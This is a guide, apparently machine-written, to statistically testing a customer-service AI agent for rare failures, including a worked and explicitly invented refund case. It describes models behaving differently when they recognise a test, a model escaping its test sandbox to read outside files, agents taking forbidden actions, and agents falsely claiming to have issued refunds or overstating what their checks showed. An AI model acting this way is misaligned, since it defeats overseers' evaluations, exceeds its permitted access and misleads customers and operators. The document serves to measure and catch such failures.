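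The effect also depends on the purpose the model attributes to the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its limits. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which altering test recognition changed safety-related behavior by different amounts and in different directions across models. No single correction factor will therefore convert test rates into live rates.

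Test recognition appears to be increasing in the newest models. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that interpret its internal activity, and a judge model checked transcripts for signs that recognizing a test had influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema fairly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Either effect is possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which the model silently treated the situation as a test. In some it behaved well, and in others it took a forbidden action anyway. Most of those transcripts came from an early version, and monitoring had already flagged them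 as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

Searching transcripts for remarks about testing will miss most cases where a model recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could use the internal activity of six open models to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers would contain one.

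Suppose the shop's agent recognizes 40% of test attempts as tests and never fails in those. In the rest, it fails 1% of the time, the same rate as in live use. The test will show a failure rate of 0.6%. If the agent recognizes 99% of the attempts, the test will show 0.01%. This assumes that recognition is equally likely in risky and ordinary cases. If the agent becomes suspicious mainly when a request is risky, even a small amount of recognition could hide most of the failures.

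To measure whether an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the tester can run the same cases with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. A difference in failure rates would show that it does. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the agent may already have recognized the test without the sentence. A third condition that replays real customers' conversations, with their consent, would help show whether it had.

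### A small continuous test on the live service

Any of these conditions can change after release. After its faults in 2025, Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on its live service. A shop can do the same on a small scale by running a fixed set of 300 cases each day, one at a random moment in each interval of about five minutes. At ten cents an attempt, that costs $30 a day.

The tester has to decide in advance how many failures will trigger an alarm. If the normal failure rate is 1%, a day's attempts contain three failures on average. A daily alarm set at nine or more failures would then go off by chance on 0.36% of days, a little more than once a year. The table compares this alarm with a weekly one.

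| Check | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 2% | If it rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 300 attempts | 9 failures | about 1.3 a year | 15% | 97% |
| Weekly, 2,100 attempts | 33 failures | about one every two years | 93% | almost 100% |

The daily alarm catches a serious fault quickly, while the weekly one catches a doubling of the failure rate that the daily one would usually miss. Neither works well for an agent that normally fails once in 10,000 attempts, because a week's 2,100 attempts would usually contain no failures even after the rate had doubled.

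A false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the estimate of the normal failure rate. If two weeks of testing produce 42 failures in 4,200 attempts, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 1.35%. If the true rate is 1.3%, the daily alarm will go off by chance six or seven times a year. If the same few cases fail every day, the daily count will hardly vary, and the tester can set the alarm threshold much lower.

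Some faults won't raise the daily total enough to set off an alarm based on it. If the agent fails in every session for fourteen minutes a day, as in one of the earlier examples, that adds only about three failures to the total. A separate alarm for three failures in a row would usually catch this fault within a few days. At a steady 1% failure rate, it would go off by chance about once in nine years.

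After an alarm, the tester should save the logs and immediately run the whole set again. If the second run also has nine or more failures, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A normal second run doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because the fault may have been temporary. The tester should still search the saved logs for a condition that the first day's failures share.

A frozen set can reveal changes in the service but not in what customers ask for. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior, the live rate often varied more from week to week within a single model than from one model to the next. They caution that changes to the model's instructions also contributed to this variation. The shop should regularly update each request group's share of live traffic and reweight the results to match. It should also add a few new cases each week and report them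 separately, in case engineers have fixed only the failures in the frozen set.

### Test accounts and reversible actions

Continuous tests use the real tools, so their actions have to be harmless. The shop can create its own customer accounts, place orders for an item the warehouse never ships, and pay with a company card. After each attempt, a program cancels the order, reverses any refund and restores the account. The shop should leave these orders out of its sales figures and stock forecasts.

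The label that identifies a test account must stay in a system the agent can't read. The agent could also easily recognize a test if the customer is called "Test User 7" or the account has returned the same water bottle two hundred times. Rotating through several hundred accounts, each with a believable history, reduces both problems.

The payment and email systems, rather than the agent's instructions, should limit what the agent can do. For example, the company card could refuse any charge over $50, and the email system could deliver messages from test accounts only to the shop's own addresses. The Anthropic system card reports that, during external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its restricted test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it shows that technical barriers can fail, so the tester also needs a way to stop all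 the attempts at once. Actions that nobody can undo, such as shipping a parcel or contacting a bank, should stop at a simulated final step, even though this makes the test less realistic.

### Limits on reading customers' sessions

The test accounts contain no information about real customers, which is one of their main advantages. But to find out whether the test predicts live failures, the shop has to measure some live failures too, and it may not be allowed to read customers' conversations.

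In OpenAI's study, the researchers limited the intrusion by using only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. They also left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed identifying information, and published only overall rates. Excluding conversations also narrows what the result covers. If 30% of the shop's customers refuse to share their sessions, and the failure rate is 2% for them and 1% for the others, the shop will measure 1% when the overall rate is 1.3%.

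The shop can avoid much of the reading if the program suggested earlier, which checks refund confirmations against the payment records, saves only the result, the date and the type of request. The shop can then compare the live failure rate for each group with the rate in its test. People would need to read only the flagged sessions and a small random sample of the others, with the customers' permission.

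## A complete test, from first complaint to written report

This section applies the earlier methods to an example complaint. The shop, its agent and all the results are invented, but the type of failure is real. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for all the models tested. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) lists falsely claiming to have taken an action among the risks of customer-service agents, and recommends measuring whether an agent's claims match its actions.

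In a month with 10,000 sessions, twelve customers complain that the shop's refund agent announced a refund that never arrived. An engineer finds the session behind one complaint. It has 40 messages, and at message 12 the agent misread the status of an order. The customer then left for 70 minutes, came back and wrote, "Refund the $40 for order 1182." The agent replied that it had issued the refund, but the payment records show none. The engineer suspects three possible causes: something the agent said earlier, the length of the conversation, and the pause.

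### The plan

The engineer writes the plan before making any attempts.

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent's earlier replies in this session make a false confirmation more likely |
| Case | The customer's last message, with a copy of the database from that moment; the refund is due |
| Failure rule | The agent says it has issued the refund, but the payment records show no $40 refund for order 1182 ten minutes after the session ends |
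| Arms | (1) Fresh session; (2) recorded history; (3) recorded history with each agent reply replaced by neutral text of the same length; (4) recorded history with a 70-minute pause before the last message |
| Attempts | 300 per arm, each in its own session with its own seed, at the live temperature |
| Resets | Before each attempt, restore the database, delete stored memory and switch to a new test account |
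| Time slots | 6–8 a.m., 2–4 p.m. and 9–11 p.m. on ten consecutive days, with ten attempts per arm in each slot, in random order |
| Comparisons | Recorded history against each of the other arms, with a 5% false-alarm rate for all three together; length (arm 3 against arm 1) as an estimate only |
| Difference that matters | Four percentage points, enough to justify changing how the agent uses its history |
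| Stopping rule | Stop at 300 scored attempts per arm. Nobody compares the arms before then. Halt early only if a test payment reaches a real account |

Deciding in advance what difference matters, as Jarmak advises, keeps the team from changing its definition of success after seeing the results.

With 300 attempts per arm, the test is somewhat small. It has about a 75% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from 5% in a single comparison, and the correction for making three comparisons, explained below, can lower that to about 60%. Reaching the usual 80% after the correction would take about 425 attempts per arm.

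A failure requires a missing refund, so a program first searches the payment records for sessions without a correct refund. It finds 61, and two people read only those. In 38 of them the agent claimed to have made a refund, and in the other 23 it refused or admitted that a tool had failed.

### The results

| Arm | Failures | Failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
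| Recorded history | 15 of 300 | 5.0% | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| Neutral history of the same length | 4 of 300 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 3.4% |
| Recorded history with a 70-minute pause | 16 of 300 | 5.3% | 3.1% to 8.5% |

The intervals for the recorded history and the fresh session overlap slightly, but overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal. The plan is to compare the arms directly with Fisher's exact test. Its p-value is the probability of the failures splitting at least this unevenly if both arms had the same failure rate.

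A tester who makes three independent comparisons at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method, published in 1979, keeps that chance at or below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that comparison and any after it as not significant.

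| Comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history minus fresh session | 4.0 (1.3 to 7.2) | 0.0067 | 0.0167 |
| Recorded history minus neutral history | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.9) | 0.0174 | 0.025 |
| Pause minus no pause | 0.3 (−3.4 to 4.0) | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Neutral history minus fresh session | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.5) | Not tested | – |

(The intervals for the differences use Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms.)

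The first two differences are significant. The recorded history raises the failure rate, and replacing the agent's own replies with neutral text removes most of the increase. The neutral arm keeps the customer's messages, the tool results and the length of the conversation, so something in the agent's replies is the likely cause.

The evidence about content is modest. If the engineer had also planned a test of length, Holm's limit for the second comparison would have been 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and the p-value of 0.0174 would have been just above it. Dropping a comparison after seeing the results can therefore turn a negative result into a positive one, so the plan has to list the comparisons in advance.

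The two arms with the agent's real replies had a combined 31 failures in 600 attempts, and the two without them had 7 in 600. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 8,000 times. This comparison was not in the plan, so the report should present it as supporting evidence and not as a fourth test.

Length has no clear effect, but the interval still allows for an increase of 2.5 points, which would raise the fresh-session rate from 1% to 3.5%. Time of day has no clear effect either. The 38 failures split 11, 15 and 12 across the three daily slots, and chance alone would produce a distribution at least that uneven about 71% of the time.

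The agent fails in 5% of attempts with the recorded history and in about 1% of fresh sessions. The failure is therefore state-dependent but not deterministic, and correcting the history would probably not eliminate false confirmations.

### The effect of the pause that the test could have missed

The two arms with the recorded history had almost the same number of failures, but the test can't show that the pause is harmless. The interval for the difference includes increases of up to four percentage points, from 5% to 9%. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the pause raised the failure rate to about 12%. It would have missed a doubling, from 5% to 10%, about four times in ten.

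The pause arm also covers only one message after the gap. No matter how many attempts it included, it would probably have missed a fault like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only on later turns. The test shows only that a pause just before the refund request does not have a very large effect on the reply to that request.

### Finding the message that matters

The agent sent 19 replies before the false confirmation. The follow-up replaces the content of one reply at a time with neutral text of the same length and compares each edited history with the unedited one.

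Nineteen independent comparisons at the 5% level would have about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for all 19 would take about 580 attempts per arm, or 11,600 in total. Before running anything, the engineer instead chooses the seven replies that mention the order's status, the payment or the refund. With seven comparisons, about 500 attempts per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 1%, even at Holm's strictest limit of 0.05/7. The follow-up takes 4,000 attempts, including 500 new replays of the unedited history, and costs $400 at ten cents per attempt. These results are also invented.

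| History | Failures | Failure rate | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24 of 500 | 4.8% | – | – |
| Message 12 neutral | 6 of 500 | 1.2% | 0.0012 | 0.0071 |
| Message 26 neutral | 11 of 500 | 2.2% | 0.037 | 0.0083 |
| Each of the other five | 19 to 27 of 500 | 3.8% to 5.4% | Above 0.05 | – |

Replacing message 12, where the agent misread the order's status, lowers the failure rate to about the level of a fresh session. Message 26, which would have seemed important without the correction, remains a possible cause that needs its own test.

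The measured drop for message 12, from 4.8% to 1.2%, is probably somewhat too large because it is the largest of seven differences. In a real example from Jarmak, one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. The engineer can get an unbiased estimate by rerunning both the unedited history and the version without message 12 and using only the new attempts.

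### Two wrong readings of the same data

Suppose another engineer had received the complaint, tried the request 20 times in fresh sessions, seen no failures and closed the case with the note "works in a fresh session, cannot reproduce". A random selection of 20 from the 300 fresh attempts would have had an 81% chance of missing all three failures. The engineer's tries also provide no evidence about long sessions, because all 20 were in fresh ones. Even if each try had included the recorded history, all 20 would have succeeded about 36% of the time.

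The note makes the same mistake that Yang and colleagues found in programming agents' reports, which often make a broad claim based on a real but narrow check. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup alone, with a simulated client, and told the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting only what the check established. The engineer could have written, "I found no false confirmations in 20 fresh sessions, but I did not test with the customer's history."

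The opposite mistake is to report that the agent "fails 5% of the time". That rate comes from replaying one history, which the engineer chose because it had ended in a failure, so other long sessions may fail less often. If 2% of refund requests follow a history as harmful as this one and the rest resemble fresh sessions, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. The combined rate for all four arms, 38 failures in 1,200 attempts or 3.2%, depends on how many attempts the engineer assigned to each arm and does not describe any real group of customers.

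A more accurate summary would read, "In replays of one forty-message session, the agent falsely confirmed a refund in 15 of 300 attempts (5.0%, 95% interval 2.8% to 8.1%). It did so in 3 of 300 fresh sessions (1.0%, 0.2% to 2.9%) and in 4 of 300 sessions with neutral replies of the same length (1.3%, 0.4% to 3.4%)."

### What the report must contain

Research papers often leave out details needed to repeat a test. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, examined 325 experiments with programming agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. Only 15 experiments came with the exact version of all the agent software, 5 with the dates of the runs, and 31 with a full record of every attempt. For 93 experiments (29%), the paper reported how much results varied across repeated sessions. Baltes and Treude did not check linked code, which could supply some of the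 missing versions.

The version matters because agent software changes quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a study in which five agents had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At that pace, about 2 to 26 new versions could appear during the shop's ten-day test. The same study ran 35 releases of one agent with the same model and found that token use per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, with no increase in the success rate.

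Sometimes a tester can't identify the exact model. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests instructions for research agents, names the model and the service that supplied it, but acknowledges that its records don't identify a fixed version. Disclosing this lets a reader who gets different results consider whether the model has changed. The paper also discloses that full records exist for 412 of the 420 agent runs.

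In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of models and agents. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark measures, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). In its comment on the draft, Princeton University asked NIST to also recommend reporting the variation between runs of each task and the severity of failures. Reports should give severity separately because averages hide it. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason.

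*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that testers who refine a test as they go record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guide does not cover agent tests but notes that many of its practices apply to them. The network's companion article, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says evaluators should also report the purpose of the test, conflicts of interest and the reasons for withholding anything.

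Two papers give shorter lists that fit agents more closely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for the reset conditions, tools, memory and retries, and for separate counts of tasks the agent attempted, technically completed, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls for the exact versions of the test environment and tasks, and for logs detailed enough to replay a failure.

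For the main test, the table gives the details covered by this guidance and others that matter for rare failures, such as the time slots and the source of the history.

| Item | In the refund test |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to change how the agent uses its history |
| Failure rule and unit | The rule in the plan, applied per attempt at the final request |
| Agent | Model name and the vendor's version label; exact versions of the agent software, instructions and tools; temperature, reasoning setting, memory and retry rules. The vendor doesn't guarantee a fixed model, but an hourly check detected no change |
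| Starting state | Restored database, empty memory and a new test account for each attempt; planted markers confirmed the resets |
| History | One customer's forty-message session, used with permission. The engineer removed personal details before the test, so the shared file is the one the agent saw |
| Timing | The dates, the three daily slots, the random order of attempts and each attempt's seed |
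| Attempts | 1,209 started. Nine broke before the agent began, and the engineer repeated them in the same slots. All 1,200 planned attempts received a score |
| Outcomes | 1,139 correct refunds, 38 false confirmations, and 23 refusals or admitted errors, with counts for each arm |
| Severity | $40 per failure, with no payment to the wrong person |
| Grading | A program checked the payment records, and two people read the 61 sessions without a correct refund. They disagreed on two, which a third person decided |
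| Comparisons | The three planned tests with Holm's correction, the length estimate, and the unplanned combined comparison, labeled as unplanned |
| Changes to the plan | The payment test system failed during the night slot on day 4, so the engineer moved all 40 attempts to the same slot on day 11. All four arms moved together, which kept the comparisons balanced |
| Limits | One history and one request. The test could have missed a rise from 5% to 10% caused by the pause, and any fault that appears more than one turn after it |
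| Cost | About $120 for the agent's attempts |
| Conflict of interest | The shop tested its own agent |
| Shared files | The plan, case, histories, grading program, result of every attempt, and full logs. The shop withholds only the customer's identity and the test accounts' passwords |
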